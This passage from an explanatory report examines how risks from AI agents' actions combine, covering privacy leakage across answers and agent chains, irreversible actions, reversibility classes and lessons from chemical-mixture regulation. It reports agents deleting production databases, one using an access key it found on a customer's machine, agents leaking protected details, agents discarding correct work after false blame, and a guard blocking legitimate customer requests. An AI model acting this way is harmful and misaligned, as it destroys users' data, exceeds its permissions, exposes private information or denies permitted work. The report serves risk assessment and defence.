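With 100 releases at 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, for a total of about 5.9 instead of 10. The total is lower because the noise makes some answers suggest that Anna claimed and others suggest that she didn't, so they partly cancel. The second term covers the small average amount that each answer reveals, which adds up across releases. The first covers the fluctuations around that average, which grow only with the square root of the number of releases (Smith's lecture notes, *Advanced Composition*, 2025). With the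 same δ and 0.1 per release, the plain sum gives the lower total for up to 28 releases.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) derives the exact limit and constructs a series of releases that reaches it. For the 100 releases, the limit is about 4.3. The sum is more than twice that, but it requires no δ and is easy to calculate.

*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares total privacy loss, measured by ε, to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. An agent's ordinary messages cannot be budgeted this way. If the agent writes that Anna has a heart condition only when her record lists one, the message is infinitely more likely with that record than without it, so no finite ε describes it. An exact count has the same problem. Language models choose their words partly at random, but nobody has calibrated that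 randomness to hide a record. The company can therefore keep a privacy budget for a statistics tool that adds noise, and the agent can repeat the tool's answers without using more of the budget, but the budget does not cover messages that draw on the records themselves.

Lahjouji and Colaco list two problems that remain open even where the noise is in place. First, agents issue many queries in one session, so the privacy budget has to cover the whole session instead of a single query. Second, they found no framework that combines such a budget with the access rules and other protections that apply to an agent in the same run.

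### Details that multiply

Ordinary messages reveal details about people, and each detail shrinks the group that a person could belong to. Take a US population of 330 million and about 33,000 ZIP codes, the American postcodes. A ZIP code narrows the group to 10,000 people on average, and sex narrows it to 5,000. An 80-year span contains 29,200 possible birth dates, so the expected number of *other* people who share all three details is:

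330,000,000 × 1/33,000 × 1/2 × 1/29,200 ≈ 0.17

Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) used the 2000 census and put the figure at 63%. The share depends on how many people live in the ZIP code. If birth dates are spread evenly, about 84% of people are unique in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, but only 60% in one with 30,000. Even at Golle's 63%, an agent that enters all three details on a form discloses enough to single out most of the people it fills in the form for.

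The assessor can add these reductions in group size by measuring them in *bits*, where each bit halves the group. Bits add for the same reason that log-risks do. Picking one person out of 330 million takes 28.3 bits. A ZIP code provides 15.0 bits, sex 1.0 and a birth date 14.8, for a total of 30.8. A company that wants at least 300 people to fit any description its agent gives out could set a limit of 20 bits. ZIP code and sex would use 16, leaving room for the month of birth but not the full birth date.

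Rare details cost more. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 provides 16.6 bits, more than the average ZIP code.

Overlapping details reveal less together than their separate figures suggest. For someone who lives alone, household income adds nothing to personal income. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) scored how many of 24 personal attributes a model could infer, and allowed for overlap by giving less weight to attributes that largely repeat others. Multiplying the fractions for each detail gives the exact share of people who match them all if each fraction is calculated only among people who match the previous details. The assessor also needs to count the details separately for each recipient. If the airline gets the birth date and the courier gets the ZIP code, neither has both unless they share data, but a recipient may already know several details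 from elsewhere.

### Secrets split between several answers

The information leaked by two disclosures, measured in bits, can exceed the sum of what each leaks alone. Each exact count of heart claims gave the manager almost no information about Anna, but the two counts together showed whether Anna had made one.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this a compositional privacy harm and sets three conditions for it. First, each step must be lawful by itself. Second, every step must be necessary, meaning that the information would not have reached the harmful setting if any one step had been missing or different. Third, the whole chain must carry information out of the setting where the person shared it and have a real effect on that person. The second condition makes the steps a minimal cut set, so refusing any one of them prevents the harm, just as removing any one part of the lethal trifecta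 does.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether agents refuse to answer before a questioning agent can piece together a secret. In each of 119 scenarios, several agents hold one table each, such as a list of customer numbers and names or of customer numbers and purchases. No table contains the secret, but the questioner can derive it by combining several agents' answers. In one example, the combined answers suggest that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring his heart at home. The scenarios also include harmless requests that require combining answers, so an agent that refuses everything scores badly.

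The researchers compared plain step-by-step reasoning with two defenses. In the *theory-of-mind* defense, each agent considers what the questioner may be trying to learn from the whole series of questions. In the *collaborative* defense, the agents share their records of the questioner's requests and vote, and a single vote is enough to block. Each cell gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to learn the secret, followed by the share of harmless requests that succeeded.

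| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Collaborative | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Plain reasoning helped the first two models even less than the table suggests. With Qwen3-32B, the questioner failed to get the secret 31.1% of the time, but it also failed on 31.1% of harmless requests. With Gemini, both figures were 34.1%. Only the GPT-5 agents clearly obstructed dangerous combinations more often than useful ones. With the other two models, the questioner may have missed the "blocked" secrets simply through its own mistakes.

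The theory-of-mind defense protected most secrets but reduced the share of harmless requests that succeeded by 12 to 13 percentage points for Qwen and Gemini, and by two points for GPT-5. The collaborative defense protected slightly fewer secrets and caused no such drop, although about a third of harmless requests still failed. Patil and colleagues also calculated how often a harmless request succeeded *and* its sensitive counterpart failed. Gemini with the collaborative defense had the best result, 61.8%, compared with 20.5% with plain reasoning.

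Both defenses depend on someone having already noticed the danger, because the agents receive a description of the sensitive combination and a record of past questions. With that information but neither defense, GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of sensitive scenarios. Qwen blocked 29.8%, no better than without the information. The experiment did not test either defense with agents that had to recognize dangerous combinations themselves.

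On the other hand, Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for which agents to ask and what to ask them, which real attackers lack. They did this so that leakage would be near its upper limit. Better planning should therefore add little, but the questioner was always Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might carry out the same plans more successfully.

### Leaks in ordinary work

When nobody is trying to combine pieces of information, secrets seem to leak directly rather than through combination. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business with groups of 2 to 10 agents. They then tested whether an observer could reconstruct a protected detail from material that never stated it. This material included pairs of communication channels and the combined knowledge of two agents. An automated judge reported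 550 successes in 179,098 tests, but a manual check rejected all of them.

The two results are compatible because Patil and colleagues built scenarios around a dangerous combination, while Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for combinations that arose by accident. Ogundoyin and Ikram also never combined more than two sources, and the heart-monitoring example needs three. Their finding suggests that accidental combinations of two sources are rare in such work, but it is little evidence of what a determined questioner could find.

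However, in 61% to 63% of scenarios, an agent directly disclosed a protected detail where it did not belong. That share hardly changed in larger groups, but the recipients did. In a group of seven with a layered chain of command, the detail reached an agent outside the original pair in about half of the scenarios.

Adding up the per-message chances of disclosure would count many of these secrets more than once. About two thirds of first disclosures came within the first 3 of 20 turns. Agents disclosed the secret in 26% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, and in less than 3% of turns of any other kind.

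*HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for agents, allows a rough test of both adding and multiplying risks on the same leaks. It covers 729 tasks with 1,914 personal details in total that the agent should withhold, an average of 2.6 per task. The predictions below assume that every task has exactly the average.

| What the agent can recall | Details leaked | Tasks with a leak, by adding | By the independence formula | Actual |
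|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Only what the task needs | 16.7% | 43.8% | 38.0% | 31.8% |
| Everything, in its prompt | 50.8% | 133% | 84.5% | 69.0% |

Both rules work well when leaks are rare. When half of all details leak, adding gives an impossible 133%, and the independence formula is 15.5 points too high. Part of this gap may arise because some tasks contain more forbidden details than others. The rest would mean that an agent that reveals one detail about a person is more likely to reveal another. The agent without memory leaked little partly because it was often unhelpful. It was helpful in only 34% of tasks, compared with 95% for the agent with everything in its prompt.

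Low rates per task also accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that over 48 tasks, a small model leaked about 26% of a user's attributes at least once. A constant, independent risk of 0.6% per task would produce about the same share. Training the model to judge what each context permits it to disclose kept the share below 5%.

Kaneko and colleagues measured an interaction between an agent's messages over time. They simulated 300 users who each talked to an assistant in 80 sessions. An assistant with memory tends to bring up what it has recorded, often as an assumption. A user who once mentioned changing shifts may later get advice for shift workers, confirm that it fits and add a detail, which the assistant also records. When the researchers removed all mentions of some attributes from the assistant's replies during ten sessions, first disclosures of the exact values fell from 58 to 37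 per 1,000 attributes. That reduction was 2.3 times what they had predicted from the effect of each reply on the user's next message, so measuring replies one at a time and adding the effects would have missed more than half of the total.

Language models simulated the users. A pilot with eight people found an effect in the same direction, but it was too small to establish rates. Instructing the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the gain in quality.

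A safeguard can also move a leak somewhere that isn't checked. In 1,000 scenarios, *AgentLeak* (2026) found that dividing the work between several agents cut leaks in the final answer from 43.2% to 27.2%. The figure was 68.9% when the agents' messages to each other and their shared memory were included, so a check of final answers would have missed more than half of the leaks. *PiSAs* (2026) reports a similar shift after adding shared memory. With the strongest privacy instructions, inappropriate disclosures in the agents' messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. But the share of cases in which information was visible to the wrong agents rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the instructions.

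### Limits along a chain of agents

Companies often pass a request through several specialized agents, each with its own confidential data. Lahjouji and Colaco point to a formal limit on what such a chain can leak, by Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. It uses *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose agent i's output reveals at most bᵢ bits about its own secret, and each agent sees only the previous agent's output. Asif and Amiri prove that the final output of N agents reveals no more about all the secrets together than:

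2^(N−1) × b₁ + 2^(N−2) × b₂ + … + b_N

The weight on an agent's leakage doubles with each step back toward the start of the chain. For five agents at 0.1 bits each, the limit is 3.1 bits, while the plain sum is 0.5 bits. Asif and Amiri interpret the doubling as amplification and conclude that leaks by early agents matter most.

But the doubling comes from the order in which the proof counts the secrets. It is possible to start with the last agent instead. The final output reveals at most b_N bits about that agent's own secret. Whatever else it reveals concerns the earlier secrets, and it cannot reveal more about those than the last agent received, because an agent cannot pass on information it never had. The same argument then applies to the agent before it, and so on back to the first:

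Leakage in the final output ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N

The plain sum is also a valid bound, because its derivation uses only the assumptions of the original proof. Five agents that leak 0.1 bits each therefore leak at most 0.5 bits in total.

The experiments do not contradict this. Asif and Amiri ran chains of two to five small models on medical and financial questions. For one model on the medical questions, the average information an agent's output revealed about its own secret rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, and the share of secrets an adversary failed to infer fell from 42% to 21%. These are averages per agent, not measurements of the final output, so they show that agents leaked more on average in a longer chain. An assessor who measured bᵢ in a short chain would therefore enter values too low for a longer one into either formula. Penalizing leakage during training reduced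 the average information revealed to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five, but the share of questions answered correctly fell by six points.

The sum assumes that an agent learns about earlier secrets only from the message it receives. Suppose the first agent in a clinic's chain replaces each patient's name with a random code. Its output reveals nothing about who the patient is, so b₁ is zero. If a later agent can open the table that matches codes to names, it can put the name back, and the final output identifies the patient even though every agent stayed within its limit. Neither formula covers this case, so the clinic has to check what else each agent can read before relying on either.

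## Irreversible changes

An agent cannot undo the disclosure of a secret, but a file it has deleted can be restored if a copy survives. The harm that matters is the loss that remains after every refund, rollback or repair. The agent's other actions affect which repairs are possible, so adding up a fixed risk score for each action can miss a permanent loss.

### A file and its backup

Suppose the office agent works with a customer list that has one backup. The agent can delete the backup without harm while the original exists, and it can repair an overwritten original while the backup exists, but doing both destroys the list.

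| What the agent has done | Good copies left | Way back to two good copies |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the backup | 1 | Copy the original |
| Overwritten the original | 1 | Restore the backup |
| Both, in either order | 0 | None |

As with the salary file and the public folder, testing each action alone gives a total risk of zero. Scoring each action in the state the run has reached assigns the whole loss to whichever comes second, so deleting the backup scores zero if it comes first and the full loss if it comes second.

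The order of actions can also affect whether anything is lost. If the agent backs up the list and then overwrites it by mistake, the company can restore it. If the agent overwrites the list first, the new backup contains the damaged version and may replace the last good copy. Both runs contain the same two actions, so adding up a fixed score for each action gives both runs the same total.

Another weakness of a running total is that it only rises. If the agent deletes the backup at 9 a.m. and the company makes a new one at 2 a.m. the next day, the list is exposed for 17 hours and then as safe as before, but the total still includes the deletion.

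The assessor can estimate the cost of deleting a backup only if she can forecast the rest of the run. Suppose the backup covers 40 files worth $2,000 each, and the agent has a 0.5% chance of ruining each file before the next backup. The deletion then costs 40 × 0.005 × $2,000 = $400 on average. If the agent has finished editing for the day, the deletion costs nothing. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly argues that the harm from an early irreversible action includes everything that follows, because the action limits later corrections.

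### A database deleted in February 2026

On February 26, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up another website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of everything it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

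Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform started to create a second copy of the whole system. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across in an archive, and the agent unpacked it over the new one without his noticing. The agent then suggested that "destroy" would be a cleaner way to finish, and he let it go ahead. Because the state file now described the live system, the command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of student work.

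Unpacking the archive did no damage by itself. If the agent had run "destroy" before unpacking it, the command would have worked from the new list and left the live database alone. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that he had turned off the agent's permission checks and rejected its advice to keep the two projects separate.

He was calm at first, because Amazon's cloud service backed up the database every night. But deleting the database also deleted its automatic backups. As with the customer list, there was an original and a backup, but here one command removed both. This was a common-cause failure, so the backup offered no protection against this mistake.

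Amazon's support staff found a copy of the data that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that he recovered the data with their help. He still went a day without the platform, and a support plan added about 10% to his bill. He had not known that the copy existed, and until Amazon found it he had to consider that the older courses might be gone permanently. He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and a program restores one every night to check that it works.

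The same deletion can also be reversible by one route and irreversible by another. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes an agent that found an access key on a customer's computer and used it to delete a live database hosted by the company Railway. A customer who deletes a database on Railway's website has 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, which carried it out immediately and also made the backups appear unavailable. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour period to direct commands as well.

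The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records a case in which Google's coding assistant failed to create a folder but carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move a series of files there, overwriting all but one, and attempts to recover them reportedly failed. On some systems, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file to the folder's name. The first move is therefore harmless, but each later one overwrites the previously moved file.

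### Classes of reversibility

Three papers from 2026 classify what agents do by how well someone can undo it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, published in April, study users who change their minds while an agent is working. They use four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file undoes its creation.
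- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, as when the agent cancels a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no affordable compensation. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The *reversibility ratio* of a task is the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. It is fixed before the run begins and doesn't describe individual actions or sequences of actions. A deletion counts as irreversible in this scheme only if there is no backup, but the ratio doesn't change if the agent deletes the backup during the run.

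Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions contains, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses the tools that take such actions at least in proportion to their share of its toolbox. In their 15-step event-planning task, the first eight steps only search or draft, so at most seven can be hard or impossible to undo. With a ratio of 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of 11.25.

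In 1,008 simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, the user revised the request just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action. The study's method finds the earliest such action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for everything from there on, and continues. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when starting again from scratch, and the results were of similar quality (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively).

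When the ratio fell from 1 to 0.25, quality under this method fell from 3.70 to 2.92. Quality also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that knew the revised request from the start and so had nothing to undo. Something other than irreversibility therefore seems to have caused most of the decline.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, published in October, score each change an agent proposes before it happens. People who know the field write the rules for each tool, which fall into five types:

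| Type of action | Recoverability score |
|---|---|
| Has an exact inverse | Up to 1 |
| Has an inverse under a stated condition | Up to 1 if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Can be compensated at a loss | Lower for larger losses |
| Uses up a resource for good | 0 |
| Has an effect outside the system | 0 |

POLAR does score sequences, but by their weakest step and not by a sum:

Score of a sequence = the lowest score of any step in it

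One irreversible step reduces the whole sequence's score to zero, however many harmless steps surround it. The software blocks anything that scores below 0.80. This scoring method avoids the averaging that can hide a severe problem, but it cannot detect small harms that add up. For example, twenty cancellations that cost $50 each get the same score as one.

The conditional type can handle the customer list. If the rule for overwriting a file requires a backup to exist, overwriting becomes unacceptable once the agent has deleted the backup. However, the tested version checks conditions against the present state and does not simulate the state after each proposed action. If an agent proposed both actions at once, both copies would still exist at the time of the check, so the pair might pass.

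Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with six models. Blocking low-scoring actions raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one shop agent lost 0.24. At the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which count as outside effects even if the customer asked for them.

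Even the airline gains may have little to do with the analysis of reversibility. With one model, a version of POLAR that recognized only exact inverses, and so refused nearly every change, gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. The benchmark measures whether the agent completed its task correctly, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, attach a rule about autonomy to each of five classes:

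| Class | How recovery works | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act on its own |

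A change belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The deletion of Grigorev's database failed the second requirement, because a copy existed but only Amazon could restore it. By these definitions, the deletion belonged in R3.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools. Of the 203 that can change something, they put 115 (57%) in R4. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the suggestions, and 67 were higher. If such classes are turned into numbers and added up, the total is likely to depend heavily on who assigned them.

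The classes apply to single calls, but the software also has a guard that takes the session so far into account. Once an agent has read data, any call that could send information out moves to R4 unless every recipient is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs. In all 29 attacks that they could trace to a harmful action, the guard would have prompted for approval at that action. A rule that only separates reading from writing would have done so in 18. The guard would also have prompted nine more times in 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra detections depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The guard addresses dangerous sequences that end in disclosure, but it does not cover the deletion of a backup before an overwrite.

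### Undoing as a source of harm

Restoring a saved copy of a file undoes an agent's edit, but it may also destroy work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer then change it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in the four tests where the two had changed separate paragraphs. In the other four, they had changed the same line, and the software left the file unchanged. An assessor who classes an edit as reversible because a saved copy exists is assuming that nobody has changed the file since.

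Agents may also undo work that was correct. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) verified that agents' work was correct, then falsely blamed the agents for later problems. The worst of 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs, for example by rolling it back or deleting it. They measured the harm by replaying a fixed set of events, such as 60 secure connections to a website, on the final state and calculating the share that failed. This method needs no rule for combining actions, because the final state already reflects their order and any repairs. But it works only after the run, so it cannot prevent an action.

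Few benchmarks record whether a repair would have been possible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reviewed tests of consequential actions and found that none scores whether the agent kept the means to reverse those actions. These tests count a deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if it can't be undone.

### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. They showed that comparing average costs and benefits makes development look too attractive if better information will arrive later. Preserving the area keeps both choices open until then, which is valuable even to someone who does not mind risk.

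Suppose an agent is about to delete an old archive. Keeping it costs $10 for the next month and $90 after that. There is a 10% chance that the company will learn within the month that it needs the archive, and losing it would then cost $800.

- Deleting now saves $100 and has an expected loss of $80, for an average gain of $20.
- Waiting a month and deleting only if nobody needs the archive saves $90 in 90% of cases, for an average gain of $81.

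A check that compares the benefit of deleting with its expected loss approves the deletion, but it omits the $61 that the company gives up by not waiting. The value of waiting depends on what the company could learn in the meantime and what it could still do with that information, so it cannot be a fixed charge applied to every deletion.

Computer scientists later tried to give learning agents a general reason to keep options open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been without its action. Let R(x, s) be the chance of getting from state x to state s by acting as well as possible. The penalty for an action is then:

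Penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s))

In the stepwise version, the baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. The customer list has four states: both copies are good, only the original is, only the backup is, or neither is. While at least one good copy exists, all four states are reachable, so deleting the backup has a penalty of 0. Overwriting the original afterwards leaves only one of the four states reachable, for a penalty of 0.75. If the agent overwrites the original first and then deletes the backup, the penalties are still 0 for the first action and 0.75 for the second.

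A refinement discounts states that take longer to reach. With a discount of 10% per step, deleting the backup has a penalty of about 0.05, and then overwriting the original has a penalty of about 0.68. The small first penalty comes from the extra step needed to make a new backup. These penalties can be added over a run because each is measured in the state the run has reached.

The method suits small simulated worlds in which a program can list the states, but no one can list every state of a company's files, accounts and customers. A plain average also gives a state that nobody wants the same weight as one that matters. Alexander Turner and colleagues soon proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which, instead of counting states, penalizes changes in an agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Kang and colleagues list two more approaches from 2021. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained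 a model to estimate which of two events usually comes first, and used this to judge whether a change can be reversed. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained agents to recognize regions from which they could still recover. The three classifications of 2026 mostly rely on written labels and rules for each tool, which are easier to inspect but include only the dependencies that someone thought of.

### When residual losses add

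Adding the losses works well when irreversible actions are few and none affects how another can be repaired. Suppose the office agent books a flight for $400, a hotel for $250 and a train for $150, all nonrefundable, and the traveler then cancels the trip. The company loses $800, whatever the order of the bookings. Modeling interactions would take more work without changing that total.

Cancelling one refundable booking can prevent the company from cancelling another in time. If the hotel and the train both allow free cancellation until 6 p.m., each has a residual loss of zero by itself. But if the only employee who can cancel them has time for just one call before the deadline, the company loses at least $150. Before adding residual losses, an assessor should therefore check whether the repairs depend on the same backup, person or deadline.

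Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a company can set a budget for R2 actions, much as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do for purchases, but no budget lets an agent take an R4 action on its own. It is sensible to add up the risks of some actions and forbid an agent from taking others on its own, and Nagaraj and Lee's argument for preventing irreversible harm supports this approach.

Actions that need approval may also be few enough for a person to review individually. In the 1,209 harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, agents averaged about seven calls per run, and the guard would have asked for approval 1.6 times. But if the request shows only the current action, the reviewer may still approve overwriting the customer list without knowing that the agent deleted the backup that morning.

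## What to assume when the interaction is unknown

An assessor often has a risk score for each action but few records of how the actions affect each other. She can add the scores and correct the total where evidence requires it, model how the actions depend on each other, or stop combining scores and count how often whole runs end in harm. These methods need different data and go wrong in different ways.

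### Adding first and correcting later

Food regulators have to judge diets that contain many chemicals, most of which nobody has tested together. González Combarros and colleagues compare how the European Food Safety Authority, the US Environmental Protection Agency and a joint program of two United Nations agencies assess these mixtures. All three start with dose addition for chemicals with similar effects. They express each exposure as a fraction of that chemical's effective dose and add the fractions, then refine the estimate in stages.

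EFSA's first tier of exposure assessment uses cautious single figures. The second uses records of what individual people eat, and the third simulates the whole range of diets and contamination levels. A mixture that looks safe under the cautious figures rarely needs the more laborious tiers.

Regulators seldom use the independence formula in routine assessments of human health. Official reference doses typically lie below the doses that produce an observable effect, so every chemical within its limit would count as zero in the formula.

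When regulators have better toxicity data, they can replace the hazard index, which compares exposures with official limits, by a combined *margin of exposure*. A chemical's margin is a dose taken from experiments, such as one that produces a small measurable effect, divided by the actual exposure. The margins combine as follows:

1/combined margin = 1/margin₁ + 1/margin₂ + … + 1/marginₙ

Three chemicals with margins of 200, 300 and 600 have a combined margin of 100. Regulators often accept that figure for chemicals with a safe threshold, but look for 10,000 if a chemical causes cancer by damaging DNA. The combined margin is easier to interpret than the hazard index because it does not mix limits that contain different safety factors.

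Regulators add the risks of chemicals only within groups. EFSA has groups for pesticides that affect the nervous system, the thyroid, or the development of the face and skull. It prefers to group chemicals by mechanism, then by the organ they affect, and uses chemical structure as supporting evidence. Detailed information on mechanisms is missing for an estimated 60–70% of environmental chemicals, so some groups contain substances that rarely occur in the same diet. Regulators have also begun to consider *common kinetic groups*, whose members change how the body absorbs or breaks down other chemicals.

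An assessor can group an agent's actions that share a resource, such as payments from one account. Actions that change what later actions can do, such as reading a stranger's email, making a folder public or deleting a backup, belong in a kinetic group.

If regulators have good evidence of an interaction, they can adjust the terms of the hazard index before adding them. Suppose two pesticides are at 0.3 and 0.4 of their limits, for a total of 0.7. If the first makes the second three times as potent, the total becomes 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.5, which is high enough to warrant a closer look. For agents, this correction fails in the most dangerous cases, such as the salary file and the public folder, because each action's risk is zero on its own and multiplying it leaves it at zero.

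### The mixture assessment factor

Grouping works only if the regulator knows which chemicals occur together. Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, substances are mostly assessed one at a time, although a new chemical enters an environment that already contains others. The European Commission has considered a *mixture assessment factor* to allow for these coincidental mixtures.

In its simplest form, the factor divides every chemical's limit by the same number. If that number were 5, for example, each chemical would be allowed only a fifth of its old limit, so the fractions for five chemicals at their new limits would add up to 1. The factor would be too strict for a chemical that occurs alone and too lenient for a mixture of 20, whose total could reach 4.

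A newer proposal divides an acceptable total among the chemicals according to how much each contributes. A team of scientists put forward this "mixture allocation factor" in *Science* (European Commission, *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures*, 2026). It uses the image of a "risk cup", which the EPA developed for pesticides. The cup represents how separate exposures add up (The Brussels Times, *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor*, 2026).

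EU law does not currently require either version. According to Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026), news came on April 27, 2026, that the Commission would not propose a comprehensive revision of REACH. The Commission could still add the factor through a technical amendment to the law's annexes, but as of September 1 it was unclear which amendments the Commission would pursue.

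Suppliers of agent tools, like chemical manufacturers, cannot know what their products will be combined with. A company that sells a payment tool could design it to use at most a fifth of a typical customer's risk budget, but only the customer can check whether all the tools its agents use stay within that budget together.

### Modeling the dependence

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate how much AI adds to risks such as cyberattacks. They break each attack scenario into steps and calculate:

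Annual risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(all steps succeed) × damage per success

Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws thousands of random values from those ranges and calculates the annual loss for each draw, which produces a range of possible losses.

The third term depends on how the steps are related. Suppose 100 attackers each try twice a year, a successful attack costs $1 million, and each of its three steps has a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, 12.5% of attempts succeed and the expected loss is $25 million. But the experts may have said 50% because they do not know how capable the AI model is. If it is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every step, or weak, with a 10% chance, then 36.5% of attempts succeed on average and the expected loss is $73 million. A simulation that draws the three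 chances separately still gives $25 million, because it can combine a strong model's chance at one step with a weak model's chance at another.

Jackson and colleagues expect this kind of correlation, since a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Their September 2026 workshop paper compares the scenario method with another proposal that uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each event giving its probability under every combination of its direct causes. In the example, arrows would run from "the model is strong" to all three steps.

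The network needs seven probabilities instead of three: one for whether the model is strong, and two for each of the three steps. The result also depends heavily on figures that nobody has measured. If a strong model succeeds at each step 60% of the time and a weak one 40%, the average per step is still 50%, but the expected loss is $28 million instead of $73 million. Jackson and colleagues warned about this problem with guessed numbers.

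Larger networks soon become unmanageable. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent an agent that reads an error message, tries again and reads the next one. The assessor can draw a separate copy of each event for every step, but this requires many more probabilities.

The workshop paper therefore recommends using several models with different assumptions. In the example, a safeguard that halves the success rate of one step saves $12.5 million, $14 million or $36.5 million a year, depending on the model. If the safeguard costs $5 million, it is worth buying under all three models, even though they give different estimates of the total risk.

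Such models are less suitable for showing that a risk is acceptably low. Each covers only the scenarios that someone chose to include, so workshop participants thought many of them give a lower limit on the true risk. Enforcing a safety threshold requires an upper limit.

### An allowance for interaction

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, represent all interactions with one number. They divide the expected harm from an AI system among its data, its hardware and its model, and give each part a budget. They then assume that:

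Total risk ≤ data risk + hardware risk + model risk + ε

Here ε is the most that interactions can add to the total risk (it is unrelated to the ε used to measure privacy). If every part stays within its budget, the total risk is at most the sum of the budgets plus ε. A company with a fixed limit on total risk therefore has to subtract ε from that limit before dividing the rest among the parts.

The inequality would work equally well for an agent's separate actions, but it is only as reliable as the value used for ε. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that ε may need to be estimated explicitly in complex systems, but they give no general method for doing so.

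Suppose the office agent's separate actions have a total expected loss of $100 per run, and the company accepts $200, which leaves at most $100 for ε. The only interaction the assessor knows of is the exposed salary file, which would cost $50,000. The agent saves such a file in 2% of runs and makes the folder public in 5%. She could justify several values of ε:

- If the two events are independent, they coincide in 0.1% of runs, so ε is $50. She needs a reason to believe that they are independent.
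- If she knows nothing about how they are related, they could coincide in up to 2% of runs, so ε is $1,000.
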